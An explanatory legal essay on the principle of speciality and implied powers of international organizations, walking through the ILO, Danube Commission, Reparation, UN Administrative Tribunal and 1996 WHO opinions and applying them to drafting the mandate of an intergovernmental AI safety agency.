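# The principle of speciality and implied powers: how far an international organization may go beyond its founding treaty, and how to draft an AI agency's mandate

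## Why an international organization needs a legal basis for what it does

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty to do a job they cannot do, or would rather not do, separately. Examples include the United Nations, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). Lawyers also call the founding treaty a charter, constitution, statute or constituent instrument. An organization may lawfully do only what its founding treaty allows. If one of its organs (an assembly, council, secretariat or other body that acts for it) goes further, the act is ultra vires, meaning beyond that organ's legal powers.

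Under the principle of speciality, an international organization, unlike a state, has no general competence. A state can legislate on fishing, schools or software without anyone's permission, but an organization must trace whatever it does to the purposes its members gave it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave the usual formula in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an opinion in which it declined to answer a question from the WHO. The Court wrote that states give an organization powers "the limits of which are a function of the common interests" they entrust to it.

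An implied power is a power that the founding treaty does not state but that the organization holds because it needs it for its work. Such powers are necessary because drafters cannot foresee everything an organization will need. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, though the UN Charter does not mention such claims. In 1996 the court said it was generally accepted that international organizations have implied powers.

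States have begun to found organizations for artificial intelligence, including the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and there are proposals for more. Supporters fear that such a body will be too weak to act, for example that an AI safety agency's inspectors will be unable to enter a data centre because no clause lets them in. Critics fear that a small technical agency will interpret its mandate a little more broadly each year until it controls AI in general. Drafters have to consider both risks, because an organization may have implied powers that its treaty doesn't mention, but may lack even a power that everyone finds useful if it falls outside the organization's purpose.

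### A legal person separate from its members

A treaty that founds an international organization creates a new legal actor, whereas most treaties, such as an agreement to lower tariffs, only place new obligations on existing states. The International Court of Justice describes the object of a founding treaty as the creation of "new subjects of law endowed with a certain autonomy". A subject of law, or legal person, can hold rights and duties in its own name. An organization with this status can sign agreements, employ people and owe money, and its decisions are its own even when some members voted against them.

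In *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers*, Sarooshi (2003) describes a transfer of powers from states to an international organization that takes effect for each state once it ratifies the founding treaty. The legal scholar Jost Delbrück objected that, strictly speaking, the UN Charter confers the Security Council's powers, not the member states. Sarooshi finds this too formal, because the powers originate with the members acting together and are transferred through the treaty. Where the powers come from bears on whether members may have to answer for what the organization does. Sarooshi adds that the vast majority of powers are express rather than implied.

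### Purpose, function, power and competence

Arguments about mandates rely mainly on four terms, which people often confuse. The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a good example because the first court opinions on the subject concerned its founding treaty, Part XIII of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles.

The purpose of the International Labour Organization (ILO) is the reason it exists. In the preamble to its constitution, the states declared that lasting peace requires social justice, and that conditions of labour involving "injustice, hardship and privation" urgently needed improvement. The ILO's functions are the tasks it performs to achieve that purpose: collecting information on working life, studying labour problems, and proposing national laws and international agreements.

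A power is a legal ability to act in order to carry out a function. For example, the ILO's Conference, where governments, employers and workers all have delegates, could adopt a draft convention by a two-thirds vote. Every member then had to submit the draft to its own legislature or other proper authority, even if its delegates had voted against it. If that authority did nothing, the member had no further obligation. The ILO could also set up a commission to inquire into a complaint that a member was not observing a convention it had accepted, but it could not legislate.

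Competence, finally, is the field of subjects with which the organization may lawfully deal. For the ILO that field is the conditions of labour.

The distinction between function and power matters most to a drafter, but founding treaties often fail to make it clear. In *The Basis for the Implication of Powers of International Organizations*, Gadkowski ties functions to the tasks an organization fulfils, and powers to measures that have legal effects for the organization and its members. He also cites the scholar Manuel Rama-Montaldo, who found that most founding treaties use the two words indiscriminately or prefer "function"; the UN Charter is an example. "To promote the safe development of AI" is a function. It leaves open whether the agency may demand documents, enter a building or order a company to stop, so a court will have to decide by interpreting the treaty.

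### The ordinary rule for reading a treaty

Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the method for that interpretation. An interpreter reads a treaty in good faith and gives its terms their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter also takes account of the parties' subsequent practice in applying the treaty, where that practice establishes their agreement on what it means. The International Court of Justice treats the article as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, so the rule also applies to states that have not joined the Convention.

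The Court interprets founding treaties in the same way, with some additions. It regards them as treaties of a particular type and lists further matters that may deserve attention: the nature of the organization, the objectives its founders assigned to it, what it needs to perform its functions effectively, and its own practice. These additions give an organization more room than Article 31 alone. An organization's practice can come from majority votes or a secretariat's habits, whereas Article 31 requires practice that shows the agreement of the parties.

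### Farm workers and bakers: the ILO opinions of 1922 and 1926

Judges reasoned in much this way long before the Vienna Convention. Between the world wars, such disputes went to the Permanent Court of International Justice at The Hague, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. The League of Nations could ask it for an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question.

The first dispute concerned farm labour. In 1919 the ILO's Conference voted 42 to 14 to take up agricultural work at a later session. France at first objected to the timing. In October 1921 it also raised a legal doubt, because the treaty did not specifically mention agricultural workers. The Conference reaffirmed its competence by 74 votes to 20, and the League's Council then put the question to the judges.

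The case against the ILO's competence over agricultural labour rested largely on the word *industrielle*, which appears in several clauses of the treaty's French text. In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (1922), the judges conceded that the word ordinarily refers to manufacturing. They still found for the ILO, because they read the treaty as a whole. The states had set out to improve "conditions of labour", without qualification, and agriculture employed more than half of the world's wage-earners. The argument would also have excluded shipping and fishing, which nobody had suggested. Opponents had argued that the ILO's existence already limited states' sovereignty and that judges should therefore not stretch its competence. The judges accepted that this might have some force, but said the question in every case was what the terms actually meant. They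 added that no party had raised the point for more than two years after signature, which might have decided the matter if the text had been ambiguous. Two members of the court, Weiss and Negulesco, disagreed with the result.

On the same day, the judges ruled the other way on a companion question, whether the ILO could examine proposals for organizing and developing agricultural production. The ILO had disclaimed any such ambition, but France wanted an authoritative ruling. In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Advisory Opinion No. 3* (1922), the judges held that the ILO derived its existence and powers from the treaty alone, and that the states had not given it authority over production. They said, for example, that the ILO could promote any measure to benefit the workers in a cloth mill, but could not seek better manufacturing processes in order to raise output.

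They then added that the ILO did not have to ignore production, a qualification that proved important. Protecting workers from disease might require it to examine how factories used white phosphorus or white lead, and it might reconsider a proposal because it would sharply cut output. Such effects on production were incidental to the ILO's task and did not remove its authority to perform it.

The 1922 opinions show that an international organization's competence over an industry depends on what it aims to do there. The ILO could act in agriculture to protect farm workers, but not to increase crop production. By the same reasoning, an agency founded to make AI safe could study how companies train their models, since safety depends on it, but this would not give the agency a role in making the models more profitable.

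Four years later the employers raised a harder case. The Conference had adopted a draft convention that banned baking at night for everyone who made bread, "including proprietors as well as workers". A British amendment to exempt employers who did their own baking had failed by 73 votes to 36. The employers' group doubted that a labour organization could lawfully regulate the work of people who were not employees, and the ILO's Governing Body voted 17 to none to seek an opinion. In *Competence of the International Labour Organization to Regulate, Incidentally, the Personal Work* (1926), the Permanent Court of International Justice assumed for the sake of argument that an employer's own work normally fell outside the ILO's competence. It considered only whether the ILO could propose rules for that work incidentally, in order to protect wage-earners.

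The judges answered yes. They reasoned that the states had clearly meant the ILO to have very broad power to cooperate with them in protecting workers, so it was "not conceivable" that they intended to stop it from proposing measures essential to that end. Some protective rules, such as laws on shop closing hours, work only if they also bind the owner. If the states had wanted a limit that so seriously undermined the ILO's purpose, they would have written it down, whereas nobody would expect them to grant power expressly for such a special situation. The judges also looked at practice. The founding states had put a ban on white phosphorus in matches on the agenda of the first Conference, and that ban applied to anyone who made matches.

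The International Court of Justice later cited this passage as an application of the implied powers principle, but the passage gives only modest support for the principle's later development. It concerned a power to propose, and each state stayed free to refuse. The Permanent Court of International Justice also pointed to safeguards in the treaty. Any government could object to an agenda item, and two-thirds of the Conference then had to vote to keep it. Finding an unstated power to make proposals, subject to such safeguards, restricts states far less than finding an unstated power to bind them.

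### The Danube Commission, 1927

The judges stated the general rule in a case about a river commission. After the Crimean War, the Treaty of Paris of 1856 set up the European Commission of the Danube to keep the mouths of the river open to ships. States meant it to last two years, but they kept renewing it and extending its authority upstream. An 1883 treaty extended that authority from Galatz to Braila, but this stretch was in Romania, which never signed. In November 1920 a new inspector of navigation asked what powers he had there, and the only reply seems to have been advice not to use any for the moment. About a year later the Commission was arguing over a collision in the port of Galatz, where the inspector had exercised police powers. Romania's delegate called this unlawful, but Britain, France and Italy disagreed.

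The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) held by nine votes to one that the Commission had the same powers on the disputed stretch as further downstream. The ports were more difficult. The Court divided the work there by function, because two independent authorities worked in the same waters and could not be separated by territory. In a sentence that courts and scholars still quote, it reasoned that the Commission was an international institution with a special purpose and not a state, so it had only "the functions bestowed upon it" by its Statute. But the Commission had power to exercise those functions "to their full extent", as long as the Statute imposed no restriction.

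The first half states the principle of speciality. The second half allows for implied powers, since an organization may need a power its treaty doesn't mention to exercise a function fully. The proviso lets drafters rule out an implied power in advance by writing the restriction into the text.

The ruling on the ports applies both halves together. Ships under way, including those entering or leaving port, came under the Commission alone. Romania regulated ships at their moorings, along with loading and the use of port installations. But the Statute obliged the Commission to ensure free navigation and equal treatment of all flags, and local port rules could defeat either. The Permanent Court of International Justice therefore found that the Commission had a right of supervision in the ports. The Statute contained no special provision for Galatz or Braila, and the judges had no record of the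 Commission using such a right there. They called the right "a necessary corollary to the duties" the Commission already had, and made it no wider than those duties. Romania went on running the quays, and the Commission could step in only where Romanian measures obstructed navigation or favoured one flag over another.

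## When the law implies a power the founding treaty does not state

The Danube judges implied one right for one river commission. In 1949 their successors turned that reasoning into a general rule and applied it to the United Nations. Lawyers still start from the 1949 opinion when they argue about a power that a treaty leaves out. The rule is only one sentence long, and how much it permits depends on the reasoning behind it, which four of the fifteen judges did not fully accept.

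### Two questions about injured agents

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) followed the killing of Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, as Gadkowski explains in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations in the case law* (2016). Other UN agents had also been harmed. The General Assembly requested the opinion on 3 December 1948, referring to a "series of tragic events".

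The Assembly asked whether the UN could bring an international claim against a government responsible for such an injury, for (a) damage to the UN and (b) damage to the victim or to people with a claim through the victim. If the UN could claim for the victim, the Assembly also asked how to reconcile that claim with the rights of the victim's own state.

Part (b) was difficult because of a practice called diplomatic protection. When a state wrongs a foreigner in breach of international law, the foreigner's own state may take up the case. With some exceptions, a state does this only for its own nationals, and the UN has none.

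Before answering, the International Court of Justice settled two points that widened the result. It read "agent" to cover anyone through whom the UN acts, paid or unpaid, permanent or temporary. It also assumed that the state at fault had broken an obligation meant to protect UN agents in their work. This assumption strengthened the UN's case, because if a state owes that obligation to the UN, the UN can complain of the breach in its own name.

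### Legal personality and the UN's own losses

Bringing an international claim means using the ordinary methods of international law: protesting, asking for an inquiry, negotiating, or going to arbitration or court where the states concerned have agreed. The UN needed international legal personality to do so, and the Charter does not settle whether it has this. The International Court of Justice therefore looked at how the founders had set up the UN, with its own organs and special tasks. Members had promised to assist it and to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The UN also had legal capacity and immunities on its members' territory, and it made treaties. One of them, the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, creates rights and duties between the UN and each state that signs it. The judges found it hard to see how such a treaty could work unless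 both sides had international legal personality.

The International Court of Justice concluded that the UN could not do what its founders intended without international personality. It added that this did not make the UN a state, still less a "super-State". A state has all the rights and duties that international law recognizes, whereas an organization has only those that its purposes and functions call for. But the Court applied this principle of speciality loosely, accepting that a founding treaty may imply these purposes and functions without stating them, and that practice may develop them.

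The International Court of Justice then had little difficulty with the UN's claim for its own losses. It reasoned that the UN could not work effectively if every claim needed joint action by fifty-eight or more foreign ministries. The recoverable losses might include reasonable compensation the UN had to pay an agent or the agent's family, and the cost of replacing someone on a distant mission. All fifteen judges agreed that the UN could bring this claim, so even those who dissented on the victim's damage accepted one power that the Charter does not state.

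### From dangerous missions to a right to claim

Before deciding whether the UN could claim for the victim's own damage, the judges had to address the nationality rule. They noted that the rule concerned claims by states, that it already had exceptions, and that part of its basis supported the UN, because only the party to whom a state owes an obligation can complain of its breach. They refused to treat UN staff as if they were UN nationals, because that would have been a "strained use of the concept of allegiance".

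The answer therefore had to come from the Charter, which does not expressly grant such a power. The International Court of Justice held that the UN must be taken to have powers that the Charter does not expressly provide but that it holds "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". The only precedent the Court cited was the 1926 opinion on night work in bakeries.

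The argument that followed has six steps:

1. The UN's purposes and functions lead it to send agents on important missions in disturbed parts of the world.
2. Many of these missions expose agents to dangers that ordinary people do not face.
3. An agent's own state may have no legal ground to claim for an injury, or may not want to. A stateless agent has no state to ask.
4. An agent who has to rely on a government for protection may become less independent of it, although Article 100 of the Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from governments.
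5. Every agent, from a powerful state or a weak one, therefore needs to know that the UN itself will provide protection.
6. That protection includes claiming compensation for the harm the agent suffered.

The Court called this power "functional protection" because it covers agents only in their work for the UN. It reasoned that the claim is the UN's own because members accept obligations towards UN agents in the interest of the UN, not of the individuals. When a member breaks one of these obligations, the UN is enforcing a promise made to it, and the victim's loss helps to measure what the state owes. The Court adopted this view by eleven votes to four.

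Steps 1 to 5 are hard to dispute as a description of what a mediator in a war needs. Most of the disagreement is about step 6, because a legal claim against a government is only one of several ways an organization can protect people.

### Non-members and the agent's own state

The International Court of Justice voted the same way on claims against states outside the UN. It held unanimously that the UN could claim for its own damage, and by eleven votes to four that it could claim for the victim's. The Court reasoned that fifty states, representing "the vast majority of the members of the international community", could create a body with "objective international personality". A state that had never joined therefore could not answer a UN claim by arguing that the UN had no legal existence in relation to it.

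The judges supported this broad conclusion with one sentence, which relies on the number of founding states, so it would be risky to assume that an AI agency founded by a dozen states has the same standing towards non-members. Personality also gives an organization only the capacity to bring a claim. The claim still depends on the non-member having broken an obligation, and the Court simply assumed that one existed. Judge Krylov, who dissented, accepted that non-members could not deny the UN's existence as a fact, but thought that they owed it legal obligations only if they had made a special agreement with it.

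The Court voted ten to five on the conflict between the UN's claim and that of the victim's own state. It found no rule giving priority to either, expected the two to reach agreements in a spirit of "goodwill and common sense", and said that the state at fault need not pay twice. The UN could even claim against the victim's own government, because its claim depends on the victim's work for the UN, not on nationality.

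### The dissents

*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* agrees that the UN could claim for damage to itself, but on different grounds. Article 104 of the Charter gives the UN the legal capacity necessary for its functions and purposes, and Article 105 gives it the privileges and immunities it needs. The 1946 Convention lets it make contracts, own property and go to court. Hackworth reasoned that an organization that can do these things must also be able to negotiate with governments and assert claims on its own behalf. He called this a proper use of the doctrine of implied powers.

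He treated the victim's claim differently because he could find no stated power that required it. He described the UN as an organization of "delegated and enumerated powers" and presumed that the members had written down every power they wanted it to have, either in the Charter or in a related agreement. His test, the main rival to the majority's, is that "implied powers flow from a grant of expressed powers" and reach only what is necessary to exercise those expressed powers.

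Hackworth also denied that anyone had shown the power to be necessary, since UN employees kept their nationality and their governments could still claim for them in the usual way. He thought the argument about independence implied a low view of the staff's loyalty. He also pointed out that the treaties of the International Monetary Fund, the WHO, the ILO and several other bodies contain clauses much like Article 100. If that clause helped give the UN a power to claim for staff, all of these organizations would have the power too. In his view, the claim for the UN's own damage probably gave the UN everything it needed in practice, since it could recover what it had paid to victims under a contract or an established policy. If the UN wanted more, it could ask states to agree.

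*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha* argued that the precedent, the 1926 opinion, laid down no general principle and only interpreted what the parties to one treaty had intended, based on that treaty's unusually broad language about labour. Even if the principle existed, Badawi Pasha argued, the majority still had to show that the suitable protection for an agent was "precisely" a right to claim the agent's damages. He thought compensation written into the agent's contract would be quicker and more certain, and that the UN could then recover the money from the state responsible. He also asked where the obligation that the Court assumed to exist came from, particularly for a state outside the UN.

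Krylov also wanted to protect agents, but he thought states should do so through a general convention, and he accused the majority of making a new rule. Alvarez, who voted with the majority, agreed that the rule was new. He wrote in a separate opinion that the International Court of Justice had "proclaimed a new precept of international law". He approved of this because he thought it was often impossible to distinguish developing the law from creating it.

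### Testing both views against the Charter

The Charter's wording does not clearly favour either side. In Article 104, "necessary" refers to the UN's functions and purposes rather than its stated powers, which supports the majority's reading more than Hackworth's. But that article concerns legal capacity on members' territory, such as the capacity to own a building, and does not settle whether the UN can claim against a government. Hackworth also had to infer that it can. He relied partly on an "inherent right of self-preservation", which appears in none of the provisions he listed, so even a strict reading of a treaty requires some idea of what the organization is for.

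The dissenters had the better argument on necessity. The International Court of Justice called protection essential several times, but it did not explain why a contract, an insurance scheme or a payment later recovered from the state at fault would be inadequate. It had already accepted that the UN could recover reasonable compensation it had to pay. The additional power mattered where the UN had paid nothing or the victim's loss was greater than the payment, and it reassured agents before they left on a mission. These are real advantages, but they fit a reading of "essential" in this opinion as something like "needed to do the job properly" rather than "the only way available".

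### Implying from a purpose or from a stated power

According to Nishitani's *The Doctrine of Implied Powers*, Hackworth asked what was necessary to exercise a power, while the majority asked what was essential to perform a function. The tests can look alike because both are worded in terms of necessity, but they start from different parts of the treaty.

Suppose an AI agency's treaty gives it the function of assessing the risks of advanced AI systems, and one express power, to request information from its members. Under Hackworth's test, the agency may do what it needs to make those requests work, such as setting a format and a deadline or storing confidential replies securely. Under the majority's test, it may do what a serious risk assessment requires, which includes hiring expert staff, using computers and perhaps testing the systems themselves. Treaties usually describe functions in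 broader terms than powers, so powers implied from a function generally reach further than those implied from an express power.

The starting point also affects how to read a treaty's silence about a power. Hackworth presumed that the members had written down the powers they wanted to give. On that view, silence is evidence that the organization lacks the power, and anyone who wants it to have that power must go back to the states. On the majority's view, silence is weak evidence, because drafters cannot list everything.

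Drafters can choose between the two tests in the text. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea set up the International Seabed Authority, which manages mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. Article 157(2), as Gadkowski notes, gives the Authority the powers and functions "expressly conferred upon it". It also gives the Authority incidental powers, but only if they are consistent with the Convention, implicit in the express powers and functions, and necessary for exercising them. Gadkowski reads the clause as a sign that Hackworth's doubts persist. The clause is close to Hackworth's test, but it also allows an incidental power to follow from a stated function. Drafters who wanted the full strict rule would have to leave out the word "functions".

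A treaty that states a broad purpose but few powers also carries a risk. Gadkowski cites Krzysztof Skubiszewski's warning that purposes and functions sometimes cannot be separated from existing powers, and then cannot support an implied power by themselves. Gadkowski considers a broad statement of functions helpful, but advises that a treaty also list express powers from which others can follow.

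Courts have tended to combine the two starting points. In a 1956 case about the European Coal and Steel Community, the forerunner of the European Union, the European Court of Justice reasoned that a treaty's rules imply any further rules without which they would be meaningless or could not be usefully applied. In its 1971 *ERTA* judgment, it found that the European Community had the power to make transport agreements with outside states, although no clause expressly granted it. Gadkowski shows that the court relied on the treaty's transport provisions, on measures the Community had already adopted under them, and on the treaty's scheme and objectives as a whole.

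### A tribunal that binds the Assembly

The International Court of Justice soon applied its rule again. In 1953 the UN Secretary-General asked the General Assembly for $179,420 to pay awards in eleven cases. The United Nations Administrative Tribunal, which heard employment disputes between the UN and its staff, had ordered compensation for people whose contracts the UN had ended without their consent. Some governments thought the Assembly could refuse to pay, so the Assembly asked the Court for an opinion, which it gave in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954).

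The judges first decided that the Tribunal was a real court and not an advisory committee, because its judgments were final and its members were protected from dismissal. Its statute, which the Assembly had adopted in 1949, made its judgments "final and without appeal". The Assembly could dismiss a member only if all the Tribunal's other members thought that person unsuited to the work. Because the Tribunal was a court, its judgments bound the UN, including the Assembly, which is a UN organ.

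Opponents replied that the Assembly had no power to create such a court. The Charter mentions no judicial body for staff disputes, so the International Court of Justice applied its 1949 test. The UN employed its staff under complicated rules, so disputes were inevitable, and no principal organ had authority under the Charter to judge them. Staff could not sue in national courts either, because Article 105 gives the UN immunity there. The Court reasoned that an organization that promotes freedom and justice for individuals could hardly leave its own employees without a remedy. It found a tribunal "essential to ensure the efficient working of the Secretariat" and to secure the high standards of staff that the Charter requires. An AI agency with immunity from national courts would face the same problem, so it could probably create a staff tribunal lawfully even if its drafters left one out of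 the treaty.

Several governments accepted that the Assembly could create some kind of tribunal, but not one that could bind the Assembly itself. They argued that an implied power covers only measures that are "absolutely essential", and that a tribunal could function even if its judgments were not final. The International Court of Justice agreed that the Assembly could have chosen not to make them final. But having found that the Assembly had the power to create a tribunal, the Court held that the Assembly alone could decide the nature and scope of the measures.

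Gadkowski traces the doctrine to United States constitutional law. In *McCulloch v. Maryland*, Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the federal government's powers were limited, but within those limits he similarly let the legislature choose any appropriate means that were plainly adapted to a legitimate end and that the Constitution did not prohibit.

Opponents also argued that an implied power could not limit an express one. Article 17 of the Charter gives the Assembly the power to approve the budget, and a binding award would force it to approve a payment. The International Court of Justice answered that the power to approve a budget does not include a right to refuse to pay debts the organization already owes. Opponents further objected that a subordinate body cannot bind its creator. The Court replied that national legislatures regularly set up courts whose judgments bind them.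 The Assembly could still control the Tribunal by abolishing it or by changing its statute to allow review of future decisions. The Court concluded, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly had no right to refuse payment.

The opinion contains evidence against a strict meaning of "essential". The judges recorded that for at least three years before the Tribunal existed, the Secretary-General had handled staff disputes through joint administrative machinery and made the final decision himself. This may have been unfair to staff, since the head of their employer was also their judge, but the UN still operated. The judges therefore cannot have meant that the Secretariat would stop working without a tribunal.

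The United States had made this kind of argument. According to Nishitani, it identified four principles in the Charter's staffing articles, such as high standards and wide geographical recruitment, and argued that none of them required a tribunal with final judgments. Hackworth dissented again. Article 22 of the Charter expressly lets the Assembly set up subsidiary organs for its own functions, and he thought that where an express power covers a subject, nobody may use an implied power to create something "of a supposedly different kind". The majority avoided this objection by finding that judging staff disputes was not one of the Assembly's functions. The Assembly had created the Tribunal under its power to regulate staff relations.

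Nishitani reports that the Assembly later amended the Tribunal's statute so that a member state, the Secretary-General or the staff member concerned could ask for a judgment to go to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. States that disliked the implied power could therefore regulate how the Tribunal used it without having to win the argument about it.

### Inherent powers

The Norwegian jurist Finn Seyersted thought the search for an implied grant of power was unnecessary. He argued that every intergovernmental organization can perform any sovereign or international act it is practically able to perform, and that its legal position is in this respect basically the same as a state's. Under this theory of inherent powers, an act must aim at the organization's purposes but need not be necessary for them, and the founding treaty matters mainly because it can forbid certain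 acts.

Both the 1949 claim and the 1954 tribunal easily pass this test. Part of the theory's appeal is that it reaches the same results as the judges without much argument about what is essential, but it fits their reasoning less well. In 1949 the International Court of Justice contrasted a state, which has every international right and duty, with an organization, whose rights depend on its purposes and functions. Seyersted's view that organizations are nearly equal to states is hard to find in that passage.

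Under the theory of inherent powers, an organization's authority mainly covers its organs, its officials, and member states when they act as members of those organs. The organization needs a special grant to exercise authority over people or territory that a state governs. So an AI agency could not enter a data centre against the owner's will just because inspection serves its purpose and no clause forbids it. Even under this theory, which is the most generous about powers, drafters who want compulsory inspections have to write them into the treaty.

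### How much the word "necessary" limits

Critics doubt that the doctrine of implied powers is as firmly based as its supporters assume. Gadkowski reports that Jan Klabbers and Viljam Engström, two scholars of international organizations, share Badawi Pasha's reservation about the 1926 precedent, which is that the judges did not find a power from necessary implication alone. Klabbers regards the doctrine as more a product of legal scholarship than a principle of international law. He thinks it was useful while organizations were still developing but "has passed its heyday" in some of the more settled ones. The Soviet jurist Grigory Tunkin predicted that using the doctrine would lead to disrespect for treaties and chaos between states.

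According to Engström, whose account Gadkowski also cites, the Court read "necessary" more loosely in later cases. In 1949 and 1954 it asked what the UN needed to function effectively. In the *Certain Expenses* opinion of 1962, on the cost of peacekeeping, a connection with one of the UN's stated purposes could be enough to imply a power. Klabbers and Nigel White saw that as a step towards inherent powers.

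The record up to that point supports the critics. Nishitani examined opinions from 1922 to 1962 and found only one, the 1922 opinion on agricultural production, in which the judges refused to extend an organization's powers by implication. A test that organizations nearly always pass limits them only weakly. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, however, the Court used the 1949 wording and still found no power, so an organization can fail the test.

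Nishitani's reading of the 1926 bakery opinion suggests how a firmer limit could be set. He finds four tests in the opinion: the treaty had to give the organization broad powers, it could not prohibit the power in question, there had to be a convincing reason why the drafters had left that power out, and the treaty had to contain safeguards against abuse. In 1949 the Court applied only the first test, and Nishitani considers the UN's greater importance and closer integration a sufficient reason for dropping the safeguards. That reason applies poorly to a small technical agency, where safeguards would reassure states more than the word "necessary" does.

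The judges were also asked to approve only limited powers. The 1949 opinion concerned the UN's power to claim for breaches of obligations that a state already owed, and the 1954 opinion concerned its power to accept judgments against itself. Neither power allowed the UN to give new orders to a state or a private company. An implied power to shut down a training run or search a laboratory would go considerably further than what the judges approved.

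### One disputed power under the three readings

The answers below apply each theory to a hypothetical case involving the AI agency described earlier. The agency's function is to assess the risks of advanced AI systems. It has an express power to request information from members, but its treaty does not mention testing. A company offers the agency a model to test, and a member state objects that the agency has no power to accept.

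| Reading | What the agency must show | Likely answer | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, following Hackworth | It needs to test models in order to exercise its power to request information | No. It can request and read information without running a model | An express power to verify the information it receives |
| Functional, following the International Court of Justice | Testing is essential to assessing risks | Probably yes, if written information alone leaves serious risks undetected | A clause that leaves all testing to the member states |
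| Inherent, following Seyersted | Testing serves its purpose, no clause forbids it, and it has the practical means | Yes. The company's consent gives it access to the model | A clause that forbids testing, or a refusal by the company |

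## When a subject falls outside the mandate: the 1996 WHO opinion

In 1949 and 1954 the International Court of Justice found powers that the UN Charter does not state. In 1996 it decided that the WHO did not have an unstated power to take up the question it had put to the Court, which was whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law. The judges held that the legality of using such weapons lay outside the WHO's field, although nobody denied that they destroy health. The Court therefore refused to give an advisory opinion, which it had never before done to a UN organ or agency.

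### How the question reached the Court

Two campaign groups sought a ruling on nuclear weapons through different UN bodies. According to Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026), International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War concentrated on health, while IALANA, a lawyers' association, pressed for a resolution in the UN General Assembly. The health route was quicker. Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico proposed the request to the World Health Assembly, where every WHO member has a seat. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) recounts that Vanuatu's delegate described leukaemia, contaminated food and deformed babies on Pacific islands, and blamed nuclear activity there since the 1950s.

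In May 1993 the World Health Assembly voted by secret ballot, 73 to 40 with 10 abstentions, to ask the Court for an advisory opinion. It asked whether, "in view of the health and environmental effects", a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach "its obligations under international law including the WHO Constitution".

The British delegate had objected that the request was outside the WHO's competence, and the American delegate had said that arms control belonged to other UN bodies. The WHO's legal counsel advised that the health and environmental effects of nuclear weapons fell squarely within the WHO's mandate, and that the Assembly could also consider whether using them would violate the WHO's constitution. But he said that the lawfulness of their use in general was not normally the WHO's business, so the Assembly could not normally refer that issue to the Court. The Assembly's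 question mentioned both the WHO constitution and international law in general, and the judges later disagreed about what it had asked.

### Three conditions for an agency's request

The WHO is a specialized agency, meaning an organization with its own treaty and members that is linked to the United Nations by agreement. Under Article 96 of the Charter, such an agency may request an advisory opinion if the General Assembly has authorized it to make requests, the question is a legal one, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities.

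Nobody disputed the WHO's 1948 authorization to request advisory opinions, but some states argued that the question was essentially political. The International Court of Justice disagreed, because it could answer by identifying states' legal obligations and assessing whether their conduct complied with them. The motives behind the request made no difference. The Court repeated an earlier remark that an organization may have a particular need for legal advice when political considerations are prominent. Controversy about a subject therefore does not prevent an agency from asking the Court about it.

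The remaining condition was that the question arise within the scope of the WHO's activities. The Charter refers to "activities", whereas the WHO constitution and its agreement with the UN refer to "competence", but the Court saw no significant difference between the two terms in this case. It also treated this condition as a matter of jurisdiction, so if the WHO's request did not meet it, the Court could not answer the question.

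### Health effects inside, legality outside

The International Court of Justice interpreted the WHO constitution as a treaty "of a particular type", because a founding treaty is an agreement between states that also sets up a working body. That approach usually favours the organization, but here it led to a narrow reading of the WHO's powers.

Article 2 of the WHO constitution lists 22 functions, lettered (a) to (v). The Court noted that none of them expressly mentions the legality of an activity that endangers health, and that none depends on whether the situation facing the WHO is legal. It read the list as allowing the WHO to deal with the health effects of using nuclear weapons, or of any other hazardous activity, and to take preventive measures to protect people in case such weapons were used. But the Assembly had asked whether using the weapons was legal in view of those effects, and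 the Court held that this was a different subject.

The Court reasoned that the WHO's task is to prevent or treat damage to health. A nuclear explosion does the same damage whether or not it is lawful, so the WHO would need the same studies, plans and treatment in either case. The Court therefore found no "sufficient connection" between the legality of the weapons and the WHO's functions.

In its resolution, the Assembly had relied on four of those functions. Three were specific: coordinating international health work, proposing agreements on international health matters, and studying administrative and social techniques that affect public health. The fourth was the catch-all in Article 2(v), "generally to take all necessary action to attain the objective of the Organization". The objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples, so a drafter might expect this clause to cover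 anything useful that the list leaves out.

The judges rejected all four functions together, without analysing Article 2(v) separately. The most likely reason it did not help the WHO is the word "necessary". If no health measure depends on the legality of a weapon, investigating its legality is not necessary for health, however broadly the treaty defines health. On this reading, a catch-all clause gives an organization more ways to pursue its objective but does not extend the subjects it may deal with. An AI agency that may take "all necessary action" to make AI safe would still have to show that a disputed act is necessary for safety.

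The judges accepted that a nuclear attack might make whole areas inaccessible to the WHO, but held that this did not bring the legality of the attack within the WHO's activities. In 1949, by contrast, the UN's need to keep its missions working had supported an implied power. The cases may differ because in 1949 the Court assumed that a state had broken an obligation meant to protect the UN's agents, whereas in 1996 the WHO was asking, in part, whether any obligation to it existed.

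### The argument from prevention

The Assembly's best argument concerned prevention. It stated in its resolution that no health service could do much for the victims of even one nuclear weapon. Prevention was therefore the only appropriate response, and "primary prevention", stopping the cause of harm before it occurs, required clarity about whether international law permits the use of these weapons.

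The International Court of Justice gave two answers. First, it turned to a 1987 WHO expert group report on which the Assembly had relied. The group had written that the only approach was to prevent nuclear war, but that it was not its place to outline the political steps. The group thought the WHO could contribute by distributing information on the health consequences and strengthening international cooperation on health. Second, the Court held that the WHO could take only those preventive actions that fall within its functions under Article 2.

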